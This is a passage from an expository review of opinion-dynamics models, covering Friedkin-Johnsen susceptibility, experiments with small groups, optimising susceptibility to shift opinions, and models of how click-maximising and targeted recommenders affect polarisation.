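Here W is the table of weights, Λ has the susceptibilities on its diagonal and I is the identity matrix. The entries in each row of V are how much each person's initial opinion contributes to one person's final opinion, and they add up to 1.

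Abebe, Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), in *Opinion Dynamics with Varying Susceptibility to Persuasion*, use an equivalent description from earlier work, based on a random walk. A walker starts at person i and stops there with probability 1 − λᵢ. Otherwise, the walker moves to one of the people i listens to, with probabilities given by the weights, and repeats the process there. Person i's final opinion is the average initial opinion of the people where these walks end. Proskurnikov and Tempo point out that if everyone has the same susceptibility, a person's average share in the group's final opinions follows the same formula as PageRank, Google's original ranking of web pages. Google's version corresponds to a susceptibility of 0.85.

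The formula holds if everyone either has a susceptibility below 1 or listens, directly or through others, to someone whose susceptibility is below 1. The walker is then certain to stop eventually. Any people who meet neither condition follow DeGroot's rule among themselves, and the whole group's opinions settle only if theirs do.

To see why disagreement persists, suppose everyone agreed on some value c. A person with susceptibility λ below 1 would stay at c only if c = λc + (1 − λ)x(0), which requires x(0) = c. However much contact people have, they can therefore all agree only if those who keep any attachment to their initial opinions started with the same one.

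Proskurnikov and Tempo give an example of four people with opinions on the scale from −1 to 1, in which the third person listens to nobody else. The final opinions below come from the weights in that example.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial opinion | −1 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Final opinion if all have λ = 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Final opinion if λ = 0.78, 0.785, 0 and 0.714 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
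| Final opinion if λ = 1, 0, 0 and 1 | 0.39 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.37 |

Even fairly high susceptibilities, as in the third row, leave half a unit between the first person and the last.

The remaining disagreement looks different from the clusters in bounded-confidence models. If everyone gives everyone equal weight and has the same susceptibility λ, the mean opinion doesn't change and each person's distance from it shrinks to 1 − λ times its original size. At λ = 0.5, an even spread from 0 to 1 becomes an even spread from 0.25 to 0.75. Two existing camps would move closer together but stay separate, and an even spread would not split into camps.

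In a large population of this kind, if people's susceptibilities differ but are unrelated to their opinions, the average distance from the mean still falls by the same proportion, with the average susceptibility in place of λ. This agrees with the simulations in *Probabilistic analysis of agent-based opinion formation models*, where the outcome depended mainly on the population's average susceptibility. A population in which half the people were fully susceptible and half were immovable ended up with much the same overall pattern as one in which everyone was partly susceptible.

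### Two people who listen only to each other

Suppose two people start at 0 and 1 on the 0-to-1 scale, have the same susceptibility and give all their outside weight to each other. Their final opinions must satisfy

x₁ = λx₂ and x₂ = λx₁ + (1 − λ)

so they settle at λ/(1 + λ) and 1/(1 + λ), with a gap of (1 − λ)/(1 + λ). The gap is 0.67 at λ = 0.2, 0.33 at λ = 0.5 and 0.05 at λ = 0.9. Among peers, then, higher susceptibility means less polarisation.

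They swing above and below these values before settling. At λ = 0.5, both are at 0.5 after the first round, but their initial opinions then pull them apart to 0.25 and 0.75, and after smaller swings they settle at 0.33 and 0.67. An observer who stopped after one round would therefore record a consensus that doesn't last.

The result also depends on how much weight people give their own current opinion. Friedkin and Johnsen's theory often sets this self-weight to 1 − λ. At λ = 0.5, that would raise the final gap from 0.33 to 0.5, so a susceptibility estimate from one version of the model can't be used directly in another.

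When two people differ in susceptibility, the more stubborn one's opinion changes less. If the person at 0 has a susceptibility of 0.9 and the person at 1 has a susceptibility of 0.2, they end at 0.88 and 0.98. The ratio between their attachments to their starting opinions matters even when both attachments are tiny. With susceptibilities of 0.99 and 0.97, both finish near 0.75, whereas two people with equally high susceptibilities would finish near 0.5. Pironti (2018) proved in *Asymptotic analysis of the Friedkin-Johnsen model* that as everyone's susceptibility approaches 1, a group comes close to consensus, but usually at a different value from the one DeGroot's model gives.

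Proskurnikov and Tempo also describe the model as a game. Each person incurs a penalty for differing from others, weighted by λ, and a penalty for departing from their initial opinion, weighted by 1 − λ. The update rule gives each person the opinion that minimises their total penalty, given everyone else's opinions. The outcome need not be the best for the group. At λ = 0.5, our two people settle at 0.33 and 0.67, each with a squared-distance penalty of 0.111. Moving to 0.4 and 0.6 would lower both penalties to 0.1, but neither person can lower their own by moving alone.

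### One user who keeps seeing the same post

A post differs from a peer in that it never moves. Suppose a user starts at 0.2, sees a post at 0.6 again and again, and within each update gives half the weight to the post and half to their own current opinion. The final opinion x satisfies

x = λ(0.5x + 0.5 × 0.6) + (1 − λ) × 0.2

A user with a susceptibility of 0.9 ends with an opinion near 0.53, and one with a susceptibility of 0.2 ends near 0.24. If the post has weight w, a user with susceptibility λ closes a fraction λw/(1 − λ(1 − w)) of the gap between their starting opinion and the post. That fraction is 82% in the first case and 11% in the second.

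Repeated exposure can therefore shift an opinion only so far in the Friedkin-Johnsen model. The user with a susceptibility of 0.2 reaches 0.24 at the first exposure and barely moves afterwards. Under the step-size rule of the bounded-confidence models, any user who accepts the post at all will eventually reach 0.6 if they see it often enough. When exposure stops, the user's opinion stays where it is under the step-size rule but drifts back to 0.2 in the Friedkin-Johnsen model. The remaining shift shrinks by 10% per update at λ = 0.9 and by 80% at λ = 0.2. A study that measured opinions some weeks after the last exposure could distinguish the two models.

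High susceptibility, which helps among peers, can push people apart when they see different posts. Suppose two users both start at 0.5, and one keeps seeing a post at 0 while the other keeps seeing a post at 1, again at half weight. They end at 0.09 and 0.91 if their susceptibility is 0.9, compared with 0.44 and 0.56 if it is 0.2. A personalised video feed is closer to this case than to a conversation between peers. The model of a click-maximising recommender in the next section uses a similar equation.

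### Experiments with small groups

Ristache and colleagues cite Friedkin and the engineer Francesco Bullo for the claim that the Friedkin–Johnsen model is the only one of its kind backed by a sustained series of experiments on people. The judgement comes from one of the model's inventors, but Friedkin and Johnsen (2011), in *Assessing the Model*, do report tests on groups of two, three and four people.

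Friedkin, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2019) reported a later set of experiments in *Mathematical Structures in Group Decision-Making on Resource Allocation Distributions*. Groups of three or four students had to divide something, such as a diet among nutrients or a state's tax revenue among services. Each student privately wrote down an initial answer, discussed the problem for up to 30 minutes and then privately wrote down a final answer. They also distributed 100 chips among the group's members, including themselves, to show how much each had influenced their final answer. The chips gave the model's weights, and the share students kept for themselves gave 1 − λ. The researchers could then calculate a prediction for every final answer without fitting any parameter to the outcomes.

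| Task | Correlation of predicted and actual final answers | Correlation of predicted and actual changes | Final answers within the group's initial range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diet within fixed limits (80 people) | 0.98 | 0.83 | 90% |
| Choosing limits for a diet (same 80) | 0.88 | 0.77 | 85% |
| Choosing a diet within those limits (same 80) | 0.88 | 0.85 | 93% |
| Academic posts for three departments (118 people) | 0.79 | 0.81 | 89% |
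| State tax revenue (same 118) | 0.95 | 0.81 | 86% |

The correlations for changes are a better test than those for final answers. A prediction that nobody would change their answer could still correlate well with the final answers, because everybody gives carbohydrates a larger share of the diet than fat.

The chips are a weak point in this evidence. The students handed them out after settling on their final answers, and were instructed to keep chips to the extent that the conversation had not affected those answers. A student who hadn't moved would naturally keep all 100, so the measure of susceptibility already contains part of what the model is supposed to predict.

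The groups also agreed more often than the model allows. On the tax question, 31 of the 34 groups reached consensus, although the model allows exact agreement only if everyone who kept any chips started with the same answer. The researchers had told the groups to aim for agreement, which may have led people to give up the last small differences. Averaging models also cannot produce final answers outside the range of the group's initial answers, but between 7% and 15% of final answers fell there.

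Friedkin and co-authors also had groups appraise images of nine animals and two nations, Russia and North Korea, and found that people rarely violated the limits the model sets on final appraisals. Friedkin, Jia and Bullo (2016), in *A Theory of the Evolution of Social Power*, followed groups through a sequence of issues and found that the influence weights changed as their theory predicted. A person's weights in one discussion may therefore poorly predict their weights in a later one. All of this evidence comes from small groups in deliberate discussion, and applying it to people scrolling through strangers' posts is an extrapolation.

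### Changing susceptibility to shift the total

If stubborn people pull others towards them, someone could move a population's opinions by making some people more stubborn and others less so, without changing anyone's initial opinion. In 2018, Abebe and colleagues posed the problem of choosing people's resistances, 1 − λ, to minimise or maximise the sum of final opinions.

In a variant of their example, changing one account's susceptibility moves the average final opinion far more than changing one account's initial opinion. A central account has an initial opinion of 1 and a susceptibility of 0.9999. Each of its 100 contacts has an initial opinion of 0, a susceptibility of 0.99 and no other contacts. The average final opinion is about 0.01. Changing one contact's initial opinion to 1 raises the average to 0.02, while lowering the central account's susceptibility to 0 raises it to 0.99.

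How hard the best choice is to compute depends on the restrictions:

- With no restrictions, the problem is trivial. To minimise the sum, make the person with the lowest initial opinion completely stubborn and everyone else fully susceptible.
- If each person's resistance must stay within a given range but any number of people can change, efficient algorithms find the best solution.
- If only a limited number of people can change, the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time.
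- Chan and Lee (2021), in *On the Hardness of Opinion Dynamics Optimization with L₁-Budget on Varying Susceptibility*, proved that it is also NP-hard if the limit applies to the total size of the changes.

In the second version, it is enough to give each person either the most or the least resistance allowed to raise the total, so intermediate values are never necessary. This is because a person's final opinion is a weighted average of their initial opinion and what reaches them from others, and more resistance always shifts weight to their initial opinion.

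The 2018 paper wrongly argued that the problem was convex, which would guarantee that any solution that no small change can improve is the best one overall. Abebe, Chan and colleagues (2020) corrected this in *Opinion Dynamics with Varying Susceptibility to Persuasion via Non-Convex Local Search*. The problem is not always convex, but they proved that the guarantee still holds. Their algorithm for minimising the sum starts with everyone at maximum resistance and switches people to minimum resistance one at a time, and nobody needs to switch more than once. It solved the problem on networks of up to about 65 million people.

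When only a limited number of people could be changed, a greedy method that repeatedly adds the most useful person did better than simpler rules in the 2018 experiments. The method has no general guarantee, because the value of changing one person can rise or fall depending on who else has been changed. Chan and Lee found that when the total amount of change is limited, it is best to concentrate it on a few people if everyone is well connected, and to share it between people who have little influence on each other.

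The 2018 paper also used data on 548 Twitter users discussing an election in Delhi, whose opinions initially averaged 0.63 on the 0-to-1 scale. In the model, changing resistances alone could lower the average to 0.21 or raise it to 0.66. The real average rose to 0.67, so either the flawed method missed the true maximum or something outside the model moved these users.

An election depends more on the median voter's opinion than on the total of everyone's opinions. Ristache and colleagues proved that, when only a limited number of people can change, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a median within any fixed factor of the highest possible one unless P = NP. Part of the difficulty is that shifting people's opinions doesn't raise the median if they remain below the threshold. Such worst-case proofs offer little protection in practice, because the researchers' heuristics moved the median substantially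 in many of the real networks they tested by converting a small fraction of people. *Wiser than the Wisest of Crowds* (2024) applies the same kind of intervention to the accuracy of a crowd's collective judgement.

All these methods assume that the manipulator knows the network and everyone's initial opinion, and can set people's susceptibility at will. Abebe and colleagues cite psychological research on persuasion techniques, such as using official sources to persuade people who defer to authority, but that research doesn't show that anyone can raise or lower susceptibility by a chosen amount.

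### Susceptibility that depends on the opinion itself

So far each person's susceptibility has been constant. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2017), in *Discrete-Time Polar Opinion Dynamics with Susceptibility*, let it vary with the person's current opinion, on the scale from −1 to 1:

xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) + f(xᵢ(t)) × (weighted average of opinions heard − xᵢ(t))

The people they call stubborn positives have susceptibility f(x) = (1 − x)/2, which falls from 1 at the negative end to 0 at the positive end. Their example is a criminal jury, where surveys found that jurors who favoured acquittal held out more firmly than those who favoured conviction. If two stubborn positives start at −0.8 and 0.8 and give equal weight to themselves and each other, they move to −0.08 and 0.72 after one round. They eventually agree on about 0.47, whereas plain averaging would bring them to 0.

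For stubborn neutrals, f(x) = x², so people resist change most when their opinions are near the middle, as they might when 0 stands for an established norm. If anyone starts at exactly 0, everyone ends there. If everyone starts on the same side of 0, they end up agreeing on a value on that side.

Stubborn positives always reach consensus as long as the network keeps connecting everyone, even though some of them barely respond to others, because the rule doesn't refer back to their initial opinions. Their resistance to influence determines where the group agrees and how long it takes. In Friedkin and Johnsen's model, disagreement lasts because people are continually pulled back toward their initial opinions.

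A single stubborn positive with an opinion of exactly 1 never moves and eventually brings everyone else to 1. At 0.99, the same person has a susceptibility of 0.005 and moves slightly, so the group ends below 1. Over a short period the two cases would be almost impossible to tell apart, so being exactly at 1 matters more in the theorem than it could in any data.

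## Theory: one user and a feed that maximises clicks

In the models described so far, what people see does not depend on how they reacted to earlier posts, but it does when a recommender learns from clicks. Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2019), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, studied the simplest case, with one user, one issue and a news aggregator that counts clicks.

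### The user and the recommender

The user's opinion x lies between −1 and 1. Every article takes one side outright, so its stance p is either −1 or +1. After each headline the opinion becomes

x(t+1) = a x(0) + b x(t) + c p(t)

where a, b and c are the weights on the initial opinion, the current opinion and the news, and add up to 1. This is the Friedkin-Johnsen rule with a news feed in place of other people, and the user's susceptibility is 1 − a.

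The chance that the user clicks on a headline depends on how well it matches the opinion they hold when it arrives:

probability of a click = ½ + ½ x p

A user with an opinion of 0.3 clicks on 65% of positive headlines and 35% of negative ones, while a neutral user clicks on half of each. The headline changes the user's opinion whether or not they click, so clicks matter only because the recommender counts them.

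The recommender starts by showing one article from each side, in random order. From then on, it compares the share of positive headlines the user has clicked with the share of negative ones. It shows the side with the higher share with probability 1 − η and the other side with probability η, the exploration rate. If the shares are equal, it picks a side at random.

### The two long-run opinions

In simulations, one side comes to dominate the feed. If it is the positive side, the average stance of the articles is (1 − η) − η = 1 − 2η. The user's average opinion settles where another average article would leave it unchanged:

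x = a x(0) + b x + c(1 − 2η)

Since 1 − b = a + c, the solution for a mostly positive feed is

x₊ = [a x(0) + c(1 − 2η)] / (a + c)

and for a mostly negative one

x₋ = [a x(0) − c(1 − 2η)] / (a + c)

The gap between them, 2c(1 − 2η)/(a + c), is the same for every initial opinion.

Rossi and colleagues' main example has weights of 0.15, 0.70 and 0.15, an initial opinion of 0.30 and an exploration rate of 0.05. Over time, the user's opinion averages either (0.045 + 0.135)/0.3 = 0.6 or (0.045 − 0.135)/0.3 = −0.3. During a run of positive headlines the opinion approaches 0.65, then drops to about 0.35 after a single negative headline and climbs back. If the feed picks sides at random, the average article is neutral and the user's opinion averages 0.15.

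The user's long-run opinions depend on the ratio of c to a, while b affects only how quickly the user reaches them. With equal weights on news and initial opinion, a one-sided feed shifts the user's opinion by 0.45 from where random articles would leave it. If the initial opinion had nine times the weight of the news, the shift would be 0.09. These weights are illustrative, so the size of the effect is unknown even if the equation is right.

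A feed that showed everyone 95% positive headlines would also bring this user to 0.6. With a feed that maximises clicks, each user's clicks determine which side it favours, so the side can differ between users. In a population of neutral users with these weights, about half would end near 0.45 and half near −0.45.

### When the initial opinion decides the side

A mostly positive feed can last only if positive headlines keep earning the higher click rate. For a user at x, the two click rates differ by (½ + ½x) − (½ − ½x) = x, so the long-run opinion x₊ must be above zero. That requires

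x(0) > −(c/a)(1 − 2η)

and a mostly negative feed requires x(0) < (c/a)(1 − 2η). Between these limits either side can win. In the main example the limits are −0.9 and 0.9, so only users who start close to an end of the scale are sure of their side. With weights of 0.20, 0.70 and 0.10 the limits narrow to −0.45 and 0.45, and Rossi and colleagues found that 1,000 simulations for each initial opinion matched them very well.

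Inside the limits, chance in the first few clicks can affect which side the feed favours. A user who starts at 0.3 leans positive, yet the third headline is negative in about 38% of cases, because the recommender has only two clicks or non-clicks to go on. An early lead doesn't always last, and one of the published runs begins mostly negative and turns positive. But a negative feed that does take hold reinforces itself, because a user at −0.3 clicks on 65% of negative headlines and 35% of positive ones, so the recommender's records favour negative headlines.

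### Why more clicks go with more extreme opinions

When one side dominates, the overall click rate is ½ + ½(1 − 2η)|x|, where |x| is the distance of the long-run opinion from neutral. The rate is 0.77 for the user at 0.6 and 0.635 for the user at −0.3. Random articles have a click rate of 0.5 whatever the user's opinion, because extra clicks on one side offset fewer clicks on the other.

The recommender repeats content that earned clicks, without targeting or predicting the user's opinion. The repetition moves the user towards the side that content takes, and the user then clicks more often. Rossi and colleagues propose using randomness to weaken this loop. The table applies their formulas to the same user at other exploration rates.

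| Exploration rate | Opinion, mostly positive feed | Click rate | Opinion, mostly negative feed | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.77 | −0.30 | 0.635 |
| 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.72 | −0.25 | 0.60 |
| 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.635 | −0.15 | 0.545 |
| 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.57 | −0.05 | 0.51 |
| 0.50 (random) | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.50 |

Above a rate of 0.35, the mostly negative feed can no longer sustain itself for this user.

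Clicks fall faster than the opinion shift does. For a user who starts at neutral, let Δ be the distance between the long-run opinion and the one that random articles would produce. The click rate then exceeds 0.5 by

½ × (a + c)/c × Δ²

so halving the shift costs three quarters of the extra clicks. The exploration rate does not appear in this formula. Changing it moves the platform along a curve whose shape depends only on the user's weights, so in this model no amount of randomness gives both high clicks and a small shift.

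Whether a user has become more extreme depends on what their final opinion is compared with. Random articles pull the user from 0.3 to 0.15, so even a balanced feed moderates opinion in this model. Compared with their initial opinion, users who start between 0 and 0.9 and get a mostly positive feed become more extreme. The user who starts at 0.3 and ends at −0.3 has changed sides without becoming more extreme. Rossi and colleagues report that a large majority of their simulated runs ended further from neutral than they began.

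### If only clicked articles count

Rossi and colleagues assume that every headline a user scrolls past changes the user's opinion, which few people would accept about themselves. They defend the assumption by citing research in which opinions change after very little information. They make it mainly because, if every headline counts equally, any bias in the user's opinion must come from the recommender. They also call it conservative, because influence that depended on reading the article "can only result in a stronger bias on the opinion".

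Whether that is right depends on what happens when the user does not click. The opinion could stay where it is, or it could drift back towards the initial opinion. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) uses the second rule. An unclicked item drops out of the average, and the other two weights increase to make up for its missing weight. Applying each rule to the main example gives these approximate long-run opinions.

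| What moves the user | Random articles | Mostly positive feed | Mostly negative feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every headline | 0.15 | 0.60 | −0.30 |
| Clicked articles; otherwise no change | 0.30 | 0.64 | −0.32 |
| Clicked articles; otherwise drift back | 0.30 | 0.58 | −0.11 |

The claim holds under the second rule and fails under the third, where users who ignore a headline recover part of their old opinion. Under both click-based rules, a balanced feed of random articles no longer moderates anyone, and it leaves the user at 0.3. Such a user clicks on positive and negative articles in a ratio of 65 to 35, so the clicked articles have an average stance of 0.3 and don't shift the user's opinion on average.

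If clicking is what exposes users to influence, they can also defend themselves by clicking less. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh consider a platform that keeps recommending the same item. With weights of 0.4 on the initial opinion, 0.2 on the current one and 0.4 on the item, a user who starts at −1 and always clicks on an item at +1 ends at 0. If they shorten each period of clicking until they stop altogether, they return to −1. Under a third policy, the user clicks less only while their opinion has drifted further than they will tolerate, which keeps the drift within that limit in the long run. Both defences assume that users notice the drift and dislike it, but users who think the articles have persuaded them have no reason to click less.

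### A full range of stances

The other simplification, that articles exist only at −1 and +1, contributes more to the result. With only those two stances, the click probability equals 1 − |x − p|/2, so it depends only on the distance between user and article. Moderate users click less because no article matches their opinion, and they can get a better match only by moving outwards. If an article at 0.3 existed, a user at 0.3 would certainly click on it under the distance rule, and reading it would leave their opinion unchanged.

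Once moderate articles exist, the formula ½ + ½xp, by contrast, gives that perfect match a click probability of only 0.545, and the probability still rises with extremity. In models with a full range of stances, the link between clicks and extreme opinions therefore depends on which of the two rules is used.

In *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics*, Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan (2023) base the reward on the distance between the user's opinion and the item's stance. They keep the user's update rule but let opinions and stances take any value. Their recommender repeats the item with the highest reward so far and tries a random one every T steps. The user moves towards the repeated item, so a random item becomes less likely to earn a higher reward. If random items are spread evenly from −1 to 1, the chance of a higher reward generally equals the current gap between the user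 and the repeated item: 40% at a gap of 0.4, but only 10% at 0.1.

If the recommender never explores after its first random choice, each user ends at

s x(0) + (1 − s) u, with s = a/(1 − b)

where u is the stance of that first item. Lanzetti and colleagues then let initial opinions and items follow the same bell curve, centred on 0 with standard deviation σ. When the initial opinion has no lasting weight (s = 0), every user ends up at the stance of a randomly assigned item. Individuals have moved a long way, with an average squared shift of 2σ², but the population has exactly the distribution it started with.

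*The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics* (Pagan and Lanzetti, 2024), a plain-language summary, gives a simpler example of the same effect. If opinions are spread evenly from −1 to 1 and everyone's opinion changes sign, the average person moves by 1 but the distribution stays the same. Repeated surveys of different people would not detect the change, so researchers would have to follow the same individuals.

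The exact match is a special case that requires the available content to have the same distribution as the initial opinions. At s = 0.5, the spread of opinions in the bell-curve example shrinks by 29%, which a survey would detect. When the two distributions differ, the population moves towards the content. In one simulation, 5,000 users who began evenly spread between 0 and 2 shifted towards items centred on 0. In a wider set of simulations, the settings with the largest individual shifts had the smallest population shifts when the initial opinion had little weight, but this pattern faded as that weight grew. Lanzetti and colleagues scaled each measure by its own maximum, so the comparison shows where each effect peaks but little about its absolute size.

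Exploration has a stronger effect here than in the two-sided model. If every item is random and the initial opinion has no lasting weight, each user averages over many items and opinions gather in the middle. With b = 0.8, the standard deviation of opinions is a third of that of the content. Even when most items lay near −1 or +1, a recommender that explored every third step produced a distribution of opinions close to a single bell curve. Extreme content therefore splits a population only if the feed also keeps showing each user the same side.

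### One recommendation for a whole network

Rossi and colleagues' recommender learns only from the past. One that could predict how its choices would change opinions might get more clicks and do more harm. *Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks* (Sprenger, De Pasquale and colleagues, 2024) compares the two kinds on a network of users who also influence one another. Opinions run from 0 to 1, and everyone sees the same item at each step. Engagement is highest when the squared distances between the item and the users' opinions are smallest.

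The simple recommender shows the current average opinion. The planning recommender uses the network and everyone's susceptibility to plan 50 steps ahead. In 1,000 simulations with 20 users each, the planning recommender always did better, but only marginally. In the sparsest networks, where users had a quarter of the possible links, the average user ended 0.5% from where they would have been without a recommender. The largest individual shift was 92.5% with the planning recommender and 91.6% with the simple one. These percentages are relative to the opinion without a recommender, so a small move can be a large percentage. For example, a move from 0.02 to 0.0385 is a 92.5% shift.

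The two recommenders differed much more when the network contained a radical. In that example, five users started between 0.59 and 0.83 with little attachment to those opinions. The sixth, the radical, stayed at 0 and had no direct influence on the others. Both recommenders moved the five towards the radical. Planning cut the long-run mismatch cost by 57% and increased the average opinion shift by 24.9%.

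A two-user version shows why. One user, a radical, never leaves 0. The other starts at 0.7 and has a susceptibility of 0.95, so their starting opinion keeps 5% of the weight at each step and the rest is split equally between their current opinion and the feed. If the feed shows the average of the two users' opinions, the second user ends up at about 0.12. If it always shows the one item that minimises long-run mismatch with both users, the second user ends up at about 0.07. The feed cannot move the radical, so it can match both users closely only by moving the second user towards 0.

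Sprenger and colleagues proved that opinions settle within their initial range under both recommenders, as they do with stubborn extremists in bounded-confidence models. This kind of radicalisation also requires a shared feed, because a personalised feed could show each of the two users an item that matches their own opinion and would then gain no clicks by changing anyone's opinion. Sprenger and colleagues consider the planner's gains unlikely in practice, because a platform would struggle to infer how stubborn such a user is.

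### Adding diversity on purpose

De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, return to isolated users and test random diversity as a remedy. Opinions run from 0 to 1. A user above 0.5 sees items at 1, everyone else sees items at 0, and each item moves the user's opinion a fixed fraction of the way towards it. The model includes no attachment to initial opinions, so a group that starts between 0.5 and 0.7 ends up at 1, and a group that starts between 0.3 and 0.5 ends up at 0.

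The remedy replaces a share of the items with random ones drawn evenly from the whole scale. Opinions then fluctuate and the groups stay closer together, but a small share of random items has a limited effect. With 20% random items, a user who stays in the upper group sees an average stance of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 and so settles around 0.9, while the lower group settles around 0.1. Bringing those averages to 0.7 and 0.3 would take 60% random items.

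In simulations of 100 users over 30 steps, more diversity reduced both polarisation and engagement, as in the two-sided model. De Pasquale and colleagues assumed that engagement is proportional to the user's opinion multiplied by the item's stance. This suits a scale of interest in a topic better than a scale of agreement, because a user at 0 who sees an item at 0 counts as completely unengaged even though their positions match. The size of the drop in engagement is therefore a poor guide to what would happen on a political feed.

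They expect a better trade-off from a ranking rule that guarantees each viewpoint a minimum of exposure, with exposure weighted by how likely the user is to notice each place in the list. The recommender can then choose opposing items that suit the user in other ways, such as topic or style. A model in which clicks depend only on opinion distance cannot represent that advantage, because every opposing article is equally unappealing to a given user.

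De Pasquale and colleagues also caution that people sometimes engage with content they find offensive or contrary to their views. In Rossi and colleagues' model, a user who clicked more on opposing headlines would see more of them, and this would pull the user's opinion back towards the other side. A platform that maximises clicks would then make its users' opinions more moderate, unless opposing views repelled them.

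Another option is to write the harm into the recommender's objective. Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, reward engagement, again as opinion times stance, and penalise several side effects. If the penalty for a mismatch between item and opinion is negligible and the weights are the same for all users and topics, the design is sure to avoid the failures they describe when

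D + P > E² / (4X)

Here E is the weight on engagement, D penalises movement away from the opinions users would hold without the recommender, P penalises squared opinions and X penalises strong recommendations. If D, P and X are all 1, the limit on E is about 2.8. Doubling that limit requires quadrupling D + P. Beyond the limit, Mariano and Frasca give examples in which opinions grow without settling, or in which no best recommendation exists because a slightly better one is always available. Their equations don't bound opinions, but on a real scale such growth would stop at the ends. A small penalty on extreme opinions may therefore fail to contain them when engagement dominates the objective.

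### Steering a group, and a tipping point

A recommender may have a target opinion instead of a click target, as in a health campaign or political propaganda. Grünter and colleagues examined this by adding their bell-shaped influence function to a network of users who average their neighbours' opinions. On the scale from −1 to 1, a recommendation u contributes

u × exp(−k(u − x)²)

to the new opinion of a user at x, where a larger k means a narrower range of acceptable recommendations. The goal is to bring everyone to 1.

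When everyone gets the same constant recommendation, a stronger one can backfire. With k = 4, the whole group can settle only on the recommended opinion, u, as long as u is below 0.7835. Above that value, a second stable outcome appears near neutral. At u = 0.9, a group that already agrees on an opinion above roughly 0.55 rises to 0.9, while a group that agrees on 0.5 falls to about 0.05. A recommendation of 0.5 would have kept the second group at 0.5.

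That reversal depends on how the formula treats rejected messages. When a recommendation is too far from a person's opinion, its contribution is close to zero, which is also the neutral opinion, so it pulls the person towards neutral. With an ordinary gradual cut-off, a rejected message would barely move the opinion, so the group would still move slowly towards 0.9 and there would be no tipping point. Whether strong campaigns backfire in this way depends on how people respond to messages they reject, and that response is an assumption in the formula.

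Personal recommendations avoid the problem in Grünter and colleagues' model. The best choice for each user is

u = x/2 + √(x²/4 + 1/(2k))

up to a maximum of 1. With k = 4, a user at 0 should see an item at 0.35, and a user at 0.5 should see one at 0.68. Each item is somewhat further along than the user, and repeating the procedure brings everyone to 1 from any starting point. If the platform doesn't know k exactly, it should assume the narrowest plausible range of acceptance. That slows the process but still guarantees the result, whereas overestimating people's tolerance can stall it, as it did in one of the simulations. The same procedure would work for an extreme target as well as a benign one, provided that the recommender knows each user's current opinion.

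## Simulations of feeds that favour similar or popular opinions

A recommender can change where opinions end up without learning from clicks or aiming at a target. Sîrbu and colleagues modified the Deffuant pair model, in which opinions run from 0 to 1, by adding a fixed preference for pairing people with similar opinions.

### A feed that favours similar opinions

Person i is a random draw, as in the original model, but person j becomes i's partner with probability

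pᵢ(j) = dᵢⱼ^(−γ) / Σₖ dᵢₖ^(−γ)

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between the two opinions, the sum runs over everyone except i, and γ is the similarity bias. A person 0.1 away is five times as likely to become the partner as a person 0.5 away at γ = 1, and about 13 times as likely at γ = 1.6.

These ratios understate the effect because people at very small distances account for much of the total. The second and third columns below apply the formula to a user with an opinion of 0.5 among about 500 people with evenly spaced opinions. The last column uses the growth curve that Sîrbu and colleagues report for a confidence bound of 0.4, where the time to settle rises roughly as exp(γ^3.4).

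| Similarity bias (γ) | Encounters with people within 0.01 | Average gap at an encounter | Time to settle, relative to no bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 11% | 0.18 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.08 | 2.7 |
| 1.6 | 76% | 0.02 | 140 |

Sîrbu and colleagues simulated 500 people with a step size of 0.5 and averaged 100 runs for each setting. Without bias, the population changes from two clusters to one at a confidence bound between 0.25 and 0.3. Similarity bias raises the bound needed for consensus. At a bound of 0.35, the population reaches consensus without bias, but extra clusters appear once the bias strength γ reaches 1.3. At 0.32, they appear before γ reaches 1, and the average number of clusters is close to two by γ = 1.6. At 0.2, the population forms two clusters without bias and moves towards three with it. With bounds above 0.4, every run ended in a single cluster.

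An earlier version of the paper, *Algorithmic bias amplifies opinion polarization* (Sîrbu, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018), averaged 85 runs, counted only opinion clusters and called the increase in their number polarisation. The published version also measures the average distance in opinion between pairs of people and finds that similarity bias increases it.

That increase is relative to an unbiased feed. Polarisation still falls from its starting level, as it does in the unbiased model. Sîrbu and colleagues prove that the total distance between people shrinks whenever two people with different opinions move to their midpoint. Anyone whose opinion lies outside the interval between them gets closer to one by as much as they get further from the other, and anyone inside the interval gets closer overall. A feed that produces two camps instead of consensus therefore stops opinions from converging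 further, without increasing the total distance between people.

### Consensus that takes too long

The same proof shows why similarity bias slows convergence. The total distance falls in proportion to the gap between the two people who meet, and a biased feed mostly pairs people whose opinions are already very close. Even without a confidence bound, when Sîrbu and colleagues let everyone influence everyone, strong bias kept many clusters in place for a long time, although the population always reached consensus eventually. They conclude that consensus may never arrive in practice.

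They say that even a weak bias has this effect, but their growth curve barely supports that claim. At γ = 0.5, the population takes only about 10% longer to settle. The delay becomes serious somewhere above γ = 1.

Part of the delay may also come from the minimum distance set in the simulations. The formula would divide by zero for two people with the same opinion, so the simulations treat every distance below 0.0001 as 0.0001. Suppose two equal clusters have each shrunk to a point and lie 0.3 apart. At γ = 1.6, only about one encounter in 370,000 is between members of different clusters. With a minimum distance of 0.01, about one in 230 would be. A real feed would have to distinguish extremely small differences of opinion to produce the longer delay.

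Pansanella, Rossetti and Milli (2022), in *From mean-field to complex topologies*, simulated 250 users, first in a network where anyone could meet anyone and then in networks where users could meet only their own contacts. Up to about γ = 1.4, the type of network made little difference. Above that, populations ended with tens of clusters, and the sparsest network had the most. But some populations were still changing when the simulations stopped after 100,000 rounds, with an average of one encounter started per user in each round. Sîrbu and colleagues had allowed 10 million rounds.

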